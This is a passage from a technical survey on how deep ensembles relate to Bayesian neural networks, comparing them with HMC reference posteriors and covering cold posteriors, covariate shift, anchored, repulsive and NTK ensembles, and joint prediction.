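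Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Bayesian averaging assumes that one parameter setting is right and settles on it as data accumulate, while an ensemble keeps combining its members. Suppose a coin lands heads half the time, but a model allows only biases of 0.2 and 0.7. With enough flips, the posterior puts all its weight on 0.7, while an equal average predicts 0.45, which is much closer to the true 0.5. If the bias really were 0.7, the equal average would still predict 0.45 however many flips were observed.

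Other researchers have since derived ensembles as approximate Bayesian inference. Measuring how close the approximation comes in practice requires comparing it with something near the exact posterior.

### A reference posterior

Izmailov and colleagues used HMC to build a reference for ResNet-20, a small image classifier. They trained it on 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a subset that divides evenly among 512 chips. They left out data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly shifted and flipped copies of the images, because it has no clear meaning as a likelihood. Each weight had a Gaussian prior with variance 1/5.

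Each HMC draw follows the simulated path of a particle through parameter space. If the path is too short, the new draw resembles the previous one. Izmailov and colleagues chose the length by assuming that the prior largely sets the posterior's width. On a spherical Gaussian with standard deviation α, the particle oscillates with period 2πα. After a quarter of a period, its position depends only on its random starting momentum, so the draw is independent of the last one. With α = √(1/5), a quarter period has length 0.702. At a step size of 0.00001, that takes 70,248 steps, each needing a pass through all the training images.

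The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run used three chains with separate starting points, keeping 240 draws from each after discarding the first 50. It took more than 60 million passes through the data, about 2,400 times as many as training an ensemble of 50 networks.

### How close the cheaper methods come

Izmailov and colleagues compared each method's predictions with those of HMC using two measures. Agreement is the share of test images for which both methods give the highest probability to the same label. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two methods' probabilities across all labels, averaged over images. If HMC gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3 while another method gives 0.6 and 0.4, the top labels agree and the distance for that image is 0.1.

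Besides the ensemble and mean-field variational inference, the comparison also included four stochastic-gradient samplers. The simplest, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes small-batch gradient steps and adds random noise to each. The second sampler adds momentum, the third also uses a step size that repeatedly rises and falls, and the fourth also rescales the steps. All four skip HMC's accept-or-reject correction, so they sample a somewhat distorted posterior.

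The table also gives results for test images corrupted in 16 ways, such as with noise or blur. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
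| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| SGLD with momentum | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| With momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| With momentum, cyclical steps and rescaling | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 | 73.4% | 79.7% |

The ensemble came much closer to HMC than a single network did, and closer than variational inference, which is designed to approximate the posterior. It was about as close as SGLD. In the numbers Izmailov and colleagues report, the ensemble is slightly behind both SGLD and its momentum version in total variation on clean images, although their text says it beat them. Its advantage over those two samplers was a small one, in agreement on corrupted images.

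High agreement is limited evidence that two methods treat uncertainty similarly, because classifiers with accuracies of 89.6% and 88.5% must both be right, and therefore agree, on at least 78% of the images. The ensemble had 50 members, ten times the recommended number, and the experiment doesn't show how closely five members would match HMC. Its members trained with a weight penalty that corresponds to a prior variance of 1/10, half of HMC's, so some of the remaining difference from HMC may come from the different prior. Both measures compare predictions one image at a time, so they test marginal but not joint predictions.

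The ensemble was more confident than HMC and better calibrated, so the best-calibrated method was not the one closest to the reference. HMC tended to be less confident than its accuracy warranted.

### Disagreement between the chains

HMC is exact only in the limit of an infinitely long run, so the reference needs checking. Izmailov and colleagues used a diagnostic that compares the variation across chains with the variation within them and is close to 1 when the chains have converged. It was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities, a looser standard than the 1.01 mentioned earlier, but very large for some individual weights. They concluded that the chains differ in weight space but cover much the same predictions.

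Sharma and colleagues reexamined the published draws and were less convinced. They counted the images on which all three chains predict the same label, a stricter test than comparing one chain with the combined prediction of the other two. The chains agreed on about 90% of the clean test images, but on fewer than 60% under some corruptions. To test whether the limited number of draws could explain the disagreement, they resampled the first chain's draws with replacement to make artificial chains. These agreed on more than 94% of images in every dataset they tried. The real chains therefore differ far more than noise within one chain can explain, which suggests that each covers only part of the posterior and that a fourth would add new predictions. If successive draws are similar, resampling understates this noise because it treats them as independent, but very similar draws would also mean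 that the chain moves slowly through the posterior.

If the HMC reference lies a distance δ from the true posterior predictive distribution, each method's measured distance can be off by up to δ. The ensemble beat variational inference by 0.021, so its lead is certain only if δ is below about 0.01. One chain differed from the other two by 0.074, which suggests that δ may be larger. The ensemble is probably still closer to the true distribution than variational inference, because the errors would have to combine in an unlikely way to reverse the ranking. SGLD's lead of 0.005 over the ensemble is very weak evidence that SGLD is closer.

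Small networks have similar problems. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted a wavy function of one input to 500 noisy observations, using networks with one hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units. HMC predicted more accurately than mean-field variational inference at every width, but its intervals for the function were too narrow. When the test inputs came from outside the training range, the intervals of wide networks covered almost none of the true function. Sheinkman and Wade suspect that the chains explored the posterior poorly. The exact posterior may also be overconfident there, and an experiment that relies on HMC alone cannot separate these two causes.

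HMC has nevertheless remained the reference method. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg treat the HMC runs of Izmailov and colleagues as the gold standard, and they rate deep ensembles highest for the quality of their uncertainty estimates.

### Why HMC fails on corrupted images

On corrupted images, HMC was no more accurate than a single network and six points worse than the ensemble. Of the four stochastic-gradient samplers, the two that agreed most with HMC on these images were also the least accurate. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to weights that the training data do not constrain.

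In images of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black (zero), so a first-layer weight attached to one never affects the likelihood. If the weight is independent of the others under the prior, its posterior is the same as its prior, and each HMC draw gives it a random value. If noise at test time makes the pixel nonzero, that random weight passes the noise on to the rest of the network. MAP training sets the weight to zero, where the prior density is highest, so the pixel has no effect on a MAP network's output.

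Averaging over draws does not cancel the effect, because the network is nonlinear. For example, suppose a ReLU unit's only input is a corner pixel with value c, through a weight with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The weighted input averages zero, but the unit passes on only positive values, so its average output is about 0.4cσ and grows with the noise.

The same thing happens with any linear dependence among the inputs. If two pixels always have equal values in training, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, and the difference between them keeps its prior distribution. In the most extreme case, heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, HMC reached 44% accuracy and a MAP network 69%, although HMC was more than five points better on clean images. Some convolutional networks trained on digits with HMC fell to chance accuracy on brightened or foggy images, while an ensemble of ten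 stayed above 90%.

The ensemble is robust because it departs from the posterior. Its weight penalty pushes the weights that the training data do not constrain to zero in every member, while the exact posterior leaves them random. Without the penalty, these weights would get no gradient and would keep their random starting values, and the ensemble would lose this robustness. The result is evidence against the prior more than against averaging. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues made HMC more robust with a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions in which the training inputs do not vary. Changing only the prior's shape, by giving it heavier tails, did not help.

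### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, raised a more general doubt about the exact posterior as a goal. They raised the posterior to a power:

p_T(θ | D) ∝ [p(D | θ) p(θ)]^(1/T),

where T is the temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. A cold posterior, with T below 1, is sharper. It amounts to counting every training example 1/T times and narrowing the prior as well. As T approaches zero, only the MAP estimate remains. In the earlier straight-line example, T = 0.1 leaves the mean prediction unchanged and cuts the variance at x = 3 that comes from the weights from 4.6 to 0.46.

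Wenzel and colleagues used a stochastic-gradient sampler and found that the ordinary posterior of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 predicted worse than a single trained network. Sharpening the posterior to temperatures below 1/10 clearly improved accuracy and likelihood, and still did so at T = 0.0001. A text classifier for film reviews did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Many earlier papers had also used sharpened posteriors, sometimes by accident. Wenzel and colleagues asked what use a more accurate approximation would be if the true posterior predicts poorly.

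On synthetic data generated from the model's own prior, the best temperature was 1 for both the paper's sampler and HMC. Theory predicts this when the model is correct, so the effect on real data points to a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the sampling.

Izmailov and colleagues blamed data augmentation. They reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues with and without it:

| Normalisation and training data | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 |
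|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, augmented | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Per-example normalisation, augmented | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch normalisation, not augmented | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Per-example normalisation, not augmented | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling the posterior helped only with data augmentation. Augmented copies carry some additional information, but the likelihood counts each image once, so the posterior at T = 1 is too wide. On the film reviews, HMC had better likelihood and accuracy at T = 1 than at any other temperature tested.

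*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that each of these three factors can produce the cold posterior effect alone. Curation means selecting examples with clear labels, which makes each label stronger evidence than the likelihood assumes. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), curation explains only part of the effect, and the conditions that produce it are hard to identify.

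If the prior or likelihood is wrong, the exact posterior predictive distribution is based on a wrong model, so a closer approximation to it can predict worse. Cooling the posterior is a crude remedy. In experiments by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, a temperature of 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise, hurt on brightened and striped digits, and made little difference on average.

### Adding a local posterior around each member

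An ensemble does not capture the width of each peak, so it seems natural to combine it with methods that describe one peak well. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*. They replaced each member's single parameter setting with a distribution around it, then averaged over draws from all the distributions. The local distribution was SWAG, a last-layer Laplace approximation, or a last-layer Laplace approximation made more flexible by a learned transformation. They also tried plain weight averaging, which uses only the mean of the SWAG distribution and so has no local spread.

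The experiments used 30 trained networks for each pairing of dataset and architecture, and combined them into ensembles of different sizes. The datasets covered photographs, film reviews and the properties of molecules. The table shows the average rank by log-likelihood on ordinary test data, from 1 (best) to 5.

| Method | 1 network | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No local distribution | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
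| Weight averaging | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Last-layer Laplace, transformed | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Local distributions greatly improved a single network, but plain ensembles performed best with ten or more members. SWAG also performed worse than plain weight averaging, which suggests that the added spread caused the harm. This may be because a large ensemble already spreads its predictions enough. The 50-member ensemble of Izmailov and colleagues was, if anything, slightly underconfident, and more spread would make that worse. On data unlike the training set, local distributions gave slightly better results, but usually with worse results on ordinary test data.

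Jordahn and colleagues scored predictions against labels and had no HMC reference. The distributions may have moved the ensembles closer to the exact posterior predictive distribution while making their predictions worse. The results on corrupted images and cold posteriors show that this is possible.

### Sampling from each member's solution

One can also start a sampling chain at each trained member and average over all the draws. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, compared such sampling-based ensembles with plain ones on data generated by a known ReLU network with one hidden layer of 5 units, plus noise. The fitted networks had the same design but with 5 to 40 hidden units, so the wider ones had more units than they needed. The table shows the log-probability that each kind of ensemble, with ten members, gave to the test labels (higher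 is better).

| Training points | Hidden units | Plain ensemble | Sampling-based ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5 | −629 | 191 |
| 64 | 40 | −292 | −291 |
| 256 | 5 | −97 | 324 |
| 256 | 40 | 185 | 199 |
| 2,048 | 5 | −24 | 361 |
| 2,048 | 40 | 374 | 377 |

Sampling helped greatly in networks of the true width and very little in the widest ones. With 2,048 points and 5 units, the results of both methods varied by about 750 between runs, so the gap between them is uncertain. The plain ensembles' errors were also large and erratic at this width, which suggests that some members got stuck in poor solutions, as often happens with narrow networks.

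Rügamer's theory covers the limit of unlimited data. In a network of the true width, the posterior then shrinks to parameter settings that give the same function and differ only in the order of the hidden units. A deep ensemble converges to the same distribution if its members all reach that function. In a wider network, several units can jointly reproduce one true unit, with its output divided among them in any proportion, and the posterior stays spread over all these divisions. A plain ensemble does not reproduce this spread, but this does not affect predictions because every division gives the same function.

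## Derivations of deep ensembles as Bayesian averaging

A deep ensemble's predictions can come close to those of HMC, but we can't tell from measurements on one image classifier why this happens or when to expect it elsewhere. Several papers instead try to derive ensembles from Bayes' rule. These papers make different assumptions, and some change how the ensemble members are trained.

### Members at the peaks of the posterior

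Wilson and Izmailov gave the best-known argument in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020). With common priors and likelihoods, most of the posterior's mass lies near parameter settings that fit the training data well. Ordinary training finds such settings, and different random starts lead to different ones. Averaging the ensemble's predictions is therefore a crude approximation to the Bayesian integral, using one point in each region that a member reaches.

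Training with a weight penalty connects deep ensembles more closely to Bayesian averaging. McAfee and Barnes (2025) point out in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, a study of El Niño forecasts, that each member is then at a local peak of the posterior.

A peak can represent the region around it poorly. In the straight-line example, the posterior's only peak is at an intercept of 0.8 and a slope of 0.6. Every member trained with the matching penalty would end there and make the same prediction at x = 3, although uncertainty about the weights should contribute a variance of 4.6. The ensemble also weights its members equally, whereas the posterior weights a region by its total mass. For a bell-shaped peak over one parameter, the mass is proportional to height times width, so a peak half as high and four times as wide as another should get twice the weight.

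Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, find the intuition linking deep ensembles to Bayesian averaging sensible, but call the connection approximate and not rigorous. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) makes a related case using variational inference. Its approximation needs only simple post-processing of an ordinary ensemble.

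### Exact posterior draws in a linear model

For a linear model with Gaussian noise, a modified ensemble samples the posterior exactly. Take the Bayesian last layer from earlier, with noise variance s², prior variance α, posterior covariance V = (I/α + ΦᵀΦ/s²)⁻¹ and posterior mean m = VΦᵀY/s². Each member trains in three steps:

- draw a weight vector w₀ from the prior;
- add fresh Gaussian noise e, with variance s², to the training labels;
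- find the w that minimises ‖Y + e − Φw‖²/s² + ‖w − w₀‖²/α.

Setting the gradient to zero gives

w = V(Φᵀ(Y + e)/s² + w₀/α).

This is a linear function of Gaussian variables, so w is Gaussian. Since e and w₀ have mean zero, the mean of w is VΦᵀY/s², which is m. The label noise contributes V(ΦᵀΦ/s²)V to the covariance, and the prior draw contributes V(I/α)V. Their sum is

V(ΦᵀΦ/s² + I/α)V = V V⁻¹ V = V.

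Each member is therefore an independent, exact draw from the posterior. A large enough ensemble gets both the joint and the marginal predictions right, because each member uses its own w for all inputs.

Without the noise and the prior draws, every member minimises the same function. The penalty gives this function exactly one minimum, so all members end at m, wherever they start. The ensemble then computes the same MAP estimate M times, and its disagreement is zero. The table shows what each kind of randomness contributes in the straight-line example with infinitely many members.

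| What differs between members | Variance of intercept | Variance of slope | Correlation | Variance of prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting weights | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Label noise | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Prior draws | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.71 | 2.6 |
| Label noise and prior draws | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.41 | 4.6 |
| Exact posterior | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.41 | 4.6 |

Even exact draws give a rough approximation when there are few of them. With five members, the variance among their predictions at x = 3 averages 3.7 instead of 4.6, with a standard deviation of 2.6 across ensembles.

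### Anchored ensembles

Neural networks are not linear, but they can be trained in a similar way. In *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018) keep the prior draws but leave out the label noise. Each ensemble member has its own random parameter setting, called an anchor, and the penalty pulls the member's parameters towards this anchor instead of towards zero.

Pearce and colleagues prove that if the prior and the likelihood are both Gaussian functions of the parameters, anchors alone can recover the posterior, provided the anchors come from a wider distribution than the prior. In the straight-line example, the anchors would need a covariance with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2) instead of the identity matrix. For a network, nobody knows the right covariance in advance, because it depends on how tightly the data constrain each combination of parameters. Pearce and colleagues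 therefore draw anchors from the prior itself. The ensemble members then have the right mean but generally too little variance and too strong a correlation, as in the row for prior draws above.

The shortcut is exact in some cases. A weight that has no effect on the training predictions, such as the outgoing weight of a ReLU unit that is inactive on all the training data, stays at its anchor, which is a draw from the prior. For that weight, the prior is also the correct posterior. The shortcut is also exact when the data completely determine the sum of two weights but do not constrain their difference. Pearce and colleagues argue that networks partly meet these conditions, and that wide networks do so more fully.

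Anchoring keeps weights random when the training data don't constrain them. HMC does the same, so an anchored ensemble should share some of HMC's weakness on corrupted images.

In their experiments, the anchored ensemble's predictions came close to the exact predictions of the Gaussian process that a Bayesian ReLU network becomes at infinite width. On a housing dataset, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two fell with wider networks and larger ensembles, though a small gap remained with 40 networks of 1,024 units. Anchored ensembles did better than published results for ordinary ensembles where labels had little noise, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.37 against 1.18 on the yacht dataset, but slightly worse on the noisy protein dataset, at 2.89 against 2.83.

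Another test used networks trained on pictures of clothing and counted how often ensembles of five gave a class at least 90% probability on images of pure noise. Anchored ensembles did so 0.6% of the time, ensembles without a penalty 4.5%, and ensembles with an ordinary penalty 14.3%. The ordinary penalty made the members too similar by pulling all their weights towards zero. Accuracy on clothing was 88.0% for anchored ensembles, 89.0% without a penalty and 87.8% with the ordinary penalty.

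### Very wide networks

The linear proof also applies, with a correction, to extremely wide networks. The wider the hidden layers, the less each weight needs to move in training. In the limit, the network equals its linearised version at the starting weights. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, build on this. Let f₀ be the random function that a network computes before training. Training to zero squared error on inputs X with labels Y gives

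f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X)),

where Θ(x, x′), the neural tangent kernel, is the inner product of the gradients at two inputs.

If f₀ were a draw from a Gaussian process with covariance Θ, this formula would turn it into a draw from the posterior given noise-free labels. But the covariance of f₀ is K, which is only the last layer's contribution to Θ. An ordinary wide ensemble trained on squared error therefore cannot be interpreted as a Bayesian posterior.

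He et al. fix this by adding to each member a random function that training does not change, with covariance Θ − K. They compute it by multiplying the network's gradient at its starting weights by a random vector whose last-layer entries are zero, which adds little computation. For data with label noise, they also add noise to the labels and pull each member towards its starting weights. If only the last layer is trained instead, each member is an exact draw from the posterior with prior covariance K, but its earlier layers stay random and learn no features.

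Suppose there is one training input and one test input. Let Θ be 2 at each input and 1 between them, and let K be 1 at each input and 0.2 between them. The variance of the test prediction is then 0.96 if only the last layer trains, 1.05 for an ordinary ensemble and 1.5 for the corrected one. He et al. prove that the order is always the same, so the correction never reduces the predictive variance of a wide ensemble.

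More caution helps only when ordinary ensembles are overconfident. When trained to predict delays on the first 700,000 flights of a year, the corrected ensembles did slightly worse on the next flights and better on flights months later. In another test, networks trained on handwritten digits were also tested on images of letters, and every prediction on a letter counted as an error. Among predictions with at least 60% confidence, the corrected ensembles had over 15% lower error than the others. The same test with everyday photographs and house numbers showed no clear difference. The theory also assumes that features do not change during training, but in most useful networks they do.

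### A prior learned from the data

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues leave training unchanged and reinterpret the prior. Suppose a prior π puts all its mass on parameter settings that give the training data the same probability c. By Bayes' rule, for every setting θ in that set,

π(θ | D) ∝ π(θ) p(D | θ) = c π(θ) ∝ π(θ).

Two probability distributions that are proportional to each other are equal, so the posterior is the prior.

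Suppose that every member of an ensemble reaches the maximum likelihood, the highest probability that any parameter setting gives to the data. A prior that puts weight 1/M on each of the M members then equals its own posterior, because the members all have the same likelihood. The ensemble's average is therefore an exact posterior predictive distribution under this prior.

This prior also follows from empirical Bayes, a recognised procedure that chooses the prior from the data, here by maximising the marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over the prior, so it cannot exceed the maximum likelihood. If any prior is allowed, the best ones therefore put all their mass on maximum-likelihood parameter settings. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues conclude that a deep ensemble is a Bayesian neural network with a learned prior.

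Suppose we use this kind of prior for the bias of a coin that has landed heads on its only flip. The marginal likelihood is highest when the prior puts all its mass on the coin always landing heads, because that makes the observed flip most probable. The prediction for the next flip is then heads with certainty, while a uniform prior over the coin's bias gives heads a probability of ⅔. If the next flip lands tails, the posterior is undefined, because Bayes' rule divides zero by zero.

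The proof also covers a single network. If that network reaches the maximum likelihood, a prior with all its mass on it equals its own posterior, and a prediction with zero disagreement counts as exact Bayesian averaging. Even the maximum-likelihood condition is unnecessary. For any collection of networks, trained or untrained, that give the data positive probability, a prior that weights each network by the inverse of its likelihood yields a posterior that weights them all equally. Every such ensemble therefore performs exact averaging under some data-dependent prior, so this property does not show whether its uncertainty is any good.

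The claim's main substance is that the ensemble's prior maximises the marginal likelihood, which only partly counts in the ensemble's favour. Ober and Rasmussen found that last-layer models overfitted badly when thousands of features were tuned by this criterion, and here the whole prior can be chosen to satisfy it. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues concede that such priors may be too strong, since they make Bayesian inference trivial. They also note that infinitely many priors are equally good by this criterion, so it gives no reason to prefer a diverse ensemble to a uniform one. They suggest that a very flexible prior may still work better than the simple Gaussian priors used in most Bayesian networks, but leave open why.

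Small differences in training loss can also break the equal-likelihood condition. If two members differ by 0.0001 in average negative log-likelihood over 50,000 training examples, their total log-likelihoods differ by 5, and with equal prior weights the posterior would favour the better one by a factor of about 148. A softmax classifier that labels every training example correctly has no maximum likelihood unless its weights are bounded, because scaling up the last layer always raises the likelihood.

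### What happens as members are added

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* that, with a fixed prior, an ordinary ensemble does not converge to the posterior as it grows. If the loss has separate local minima and training runs long enough, the share of members that end in each minimum instead approaches the probability that a random start lies in that minimum's basin, the set of starting points from which gradient descent leads there.

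For example, suppose a network has one parameter, initialized from a standard normal distribution, and its loss has two minima whose basins meet at 0.5. About 69% of ensemble members end in the left minimum, regardless of the loss at the right one. If the right minimum has the same width and a total loss that is lower by 3, the posterior under a flat prior has 95% of its mass there, but only 31% of ensemble members end there.

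Wild and colleagues trace the failure to a missing term. The posterior is the distribution Q over parameter settings that minimises

(average loss under Q) + KL(Q ‖ prior),

where the loss is the negative log-likelihood and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An ordinary ensemble performs gradient descent on the first term alone. Including the KL term adds the gradient of the log prior to each member's steps, along with random noise of a fixed size. Each member then converges in distribution to the posterior, and the members can still train separately. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues summarise this work as requiring joint training with a term that encourages diversity, but noise alone is enough.

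### Repulsion between members

Members that interact can also reach the posterior, without noise. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, start from a rule for moving a population of members with density ρ(w) towards the posterior: each member moves in the direction

∇ log p(w | D) − ∇ log ρ(w).

The first term pulls members towards probable settings and the second pushes them out of crowded ones. The two cancel when ρ equals the posterior. The density ρ is unknown, so D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate it from the members' positions. They place a small bump around each member, with a kernel such as k(w, w′) = exp(−‖w − w′‖²/h), and member i follows

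∇ log p(wᵢ | D) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ).

Convergence to the posterior requires infinitely many members and an estimate of ρ that becomes exact in that limit. With few members, the result depends on h. If the posterior is a standard normal distribution over one parameter, two members with h = 1 settle at about −0.52 and 0.52, so their variance is 0.27 instead of the posterior's 1. With h = 2 or more, the repulsion is too weak and both end at zero, as they would in an ordinary ensemble.

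Weight settings that are far apart can compute the same function, so D'Angelo and Fortuin also tried repulsion between functions, comparing the members' outputs on a batch of training inputs. Others have applied repulsion to hidden features or to gradients with respect to the input, according to *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024).

On a one-dimensional regression task, ensembles with repulsion between functions closely matched HMC, while ordinary ensembles and those with repulsion between weights were overconfident in the gap between two clusters of data. The results on CIFAR-10 photographs were mixed. The last two columns show how well each ensemble separated these photographs from images of house numbers, where 0.5 is chance. One column uses the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the other uses a measure of how much the members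 differ.

| Ensemble | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Separation by entropy | Separation by member differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 0.277 | 0.843 | 0.736 |
| Repulsion between weights | 85.9% | 0.276 | 0.838 | 0.735 |
| Repulsion between functions | 84.9% | 0.282 | 0.791 | 0.758 |

Wild and colleagues compared ordinary, noisy, and noisy repulsive ensembles on eight regression datasets, and no method was consistently best. The noisy ensemble targets the posterior, but the noisy repulsive ensemble does not, because it converges to the minimum of a different objective. The noisy ensemble had the best negative log-likelihood on the concrete dataset (5.11, against 6.10 for the ordinary ensemble), but it was far worse than the ordinary ensemble on the protein dataset (43.20 against 11.22).

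They attribute this to the small number of members. In a toy problem with 2,000 minima and 20 members, 16 of the members each had a minimum to themselves under all three methods. Noise only moved these members around within their minima, and there were almost no nearby members for repulsion to push apart. A guarantee that assumes infinitely many members and unlimited training time is of little use in that setting.

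### Ensembles and larger networks

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, argue that disagreement between large networks does not measure Bayesian uncertainty. They study ensembles of networks with one hidden layer of D units, where D exceeds the number of training points. The weights into the hidden units are random and frozen, and training finds the smallest output weights that fit the data exactly. Ensemble members differ only in their random hidden units.

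They prove that the average prediction of infinitely many such networks equals that of a single, infinitely wide one. With a small weight penalty, the two predictions differ by at most an amount proportional to the penalty. An ensemble of M networks with D units each predicts much like one network with MD units. In an experiment on house prices with fully trained networks, ensembles and single networks with the same total number of parameters also had similar errors.

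Since the members' average is the infinitely wide network, the variance among them is the expected squared difference between a finite network and an infinitely wide one. It measures how much the prediction would change if the network grew. If the hidden features follow a Gaussian distribution, this variance is

(Gaussian process posterior variance at x) × C / (D − N − 1),

where N is the number of training points and C depends on the labels but not on x. It then ranks inputs by uncertainty as a Bayesian would, although its size still depends on the width. With 6 training points, going from 200 to 2,000 units divides the factor 1/(D − N − 1) by about ten, while the data are the same. ReLU features are not Gaussian, and in experiments with them even the ranking of inputs differed noticeably from the Gaussian process.

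The result by He and colleagues on last-layer training limits the scope of this argument. Dern and colleagues start all output weights at zero. If these weights instead start at random values, training only the last layer gives exact posterior draws at infinite width, so the ensemble members keep disagreeing however wide they are. Ordinary networks start with random output weights, so some of their disagreement comes from this randomness, which the zero-start model leaves out. When all layers are trained, the disagreement still doesn't match the posterior's, because K and Θ differ.

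The equivalence also applies only to average predictions. A single larger network has no members that can disagree, so even if it matches the ensemble's accuracy, it cannot reproduce the dependence between labels in the ensemble's joint predictions.

### Conditions that ordinary training meets

The table compares what each derivation requires with what ordinary ensemble training does.

| Claim about the ensemble | Condition | Ordinary training |
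|---|---|---|
| Members are peaks of the posterior | A weight penalty that matches the prior, and training to a minimum | Roughly met if there is a penalty |
| Equal weighting matches the posterior | Each peak that members reach has mass in proportion to its share of members | Nothing ensures it |
| Members are exact posterior draws | A linear model, noisy labels and a prior draw for each member | Not met |
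| Members of a very wide ensemble are exact draws | Squared error and an added random function | Not met |
| The average is exact under a learned prior | All members reach the same maximum likelihood | At best roughly met, without a penalty |
| More members bring the ensemble closer to the posterior | Suitable noise or repulsion | Not met |

A weight penalty moves ensemble members to posterior peaks but away from the maximum likelihood, so the same ensemble cannot fully meet both conditions. Small-batch training adds noise to the gradients, but the size of that noise depends on the batch size and learning rate, and it fades as the learning rate falls. This gradient noise does not replace the noise that convergence to the posterior requires.

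Even without these conditions, an ensemble's negative log-likelihood is never higher than the average of its members' losses, because the loss is a convex function of the predicted probability. If two members give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average loss is 1.20, while the ensemble averages the probabilities to 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69. In McAfee and Barnes's El Niño forecasts, performance improved up to about 10 to 20 members and then levelled off.

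## The Neural Testbed: predicting many labels together

Izmailov and colleagues compared deep ensembles with HMC one image at a time, so their results don't show how well an ensemble predicts several labels together. A group at DeepMind has studied this question in a series of papers because many decisions depend on several labels at once.

### Choosing two films

In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) imagine a website that recommends two of four films and succeeds if the user likes at least one. The user is equally likely to be either of two types, and the site has no information about which. The table gives the probability that the user likes each film.

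| User | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Second type | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Type unknown | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The user is more likely to like film 3 or film 4, taken separately, than film 1 or film 2. But the chance that the user likes neither film 3 nor film 4 is 0.27 × 0.5, or about 13%, for both types of user. Each type is almost certain to like either film 1 or film 2, so the chance that the user likes neither of those is about 1 in 22,000.

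The user's opinions of the films are independent given the type, which plays the role of θ. Multiplying the marginal predictions ignores the shared type and gives a success probability of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 for films 1 and 2, and about 0.85 for films 3 and 4. A site that has only the four marginal probabilities, even if they are exact, therefore picks the wrong pair.

Wen and colleagues also prove a general guarantee for joint predictions. Suppose an action earns a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the labels of several inputs. Let P be the exact joint posterior predictive distribution and Q a model's approximation to it. Someone who takes the best action according to Q loses, on average, at most

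√(2 KL(P‖Q))

compared with the best action according to P. By a result called Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between P and Q is at most √(KL/2), and replacing P by Q changes the expected reward of any action by no more than that distance. Q can overrate the chosen action by this much and underrate the best action by this much, which together give twice √(KL/2), or √(2 KL).

A divergence of 0.02 limits the loss to 0.2. At a divergence of 0.5 or more, the bound is at least 1, which is uninformative because no action can lose more than the whole reward. For films 1 and 2, the product of the marginals has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69, but the site loses only 0.13.

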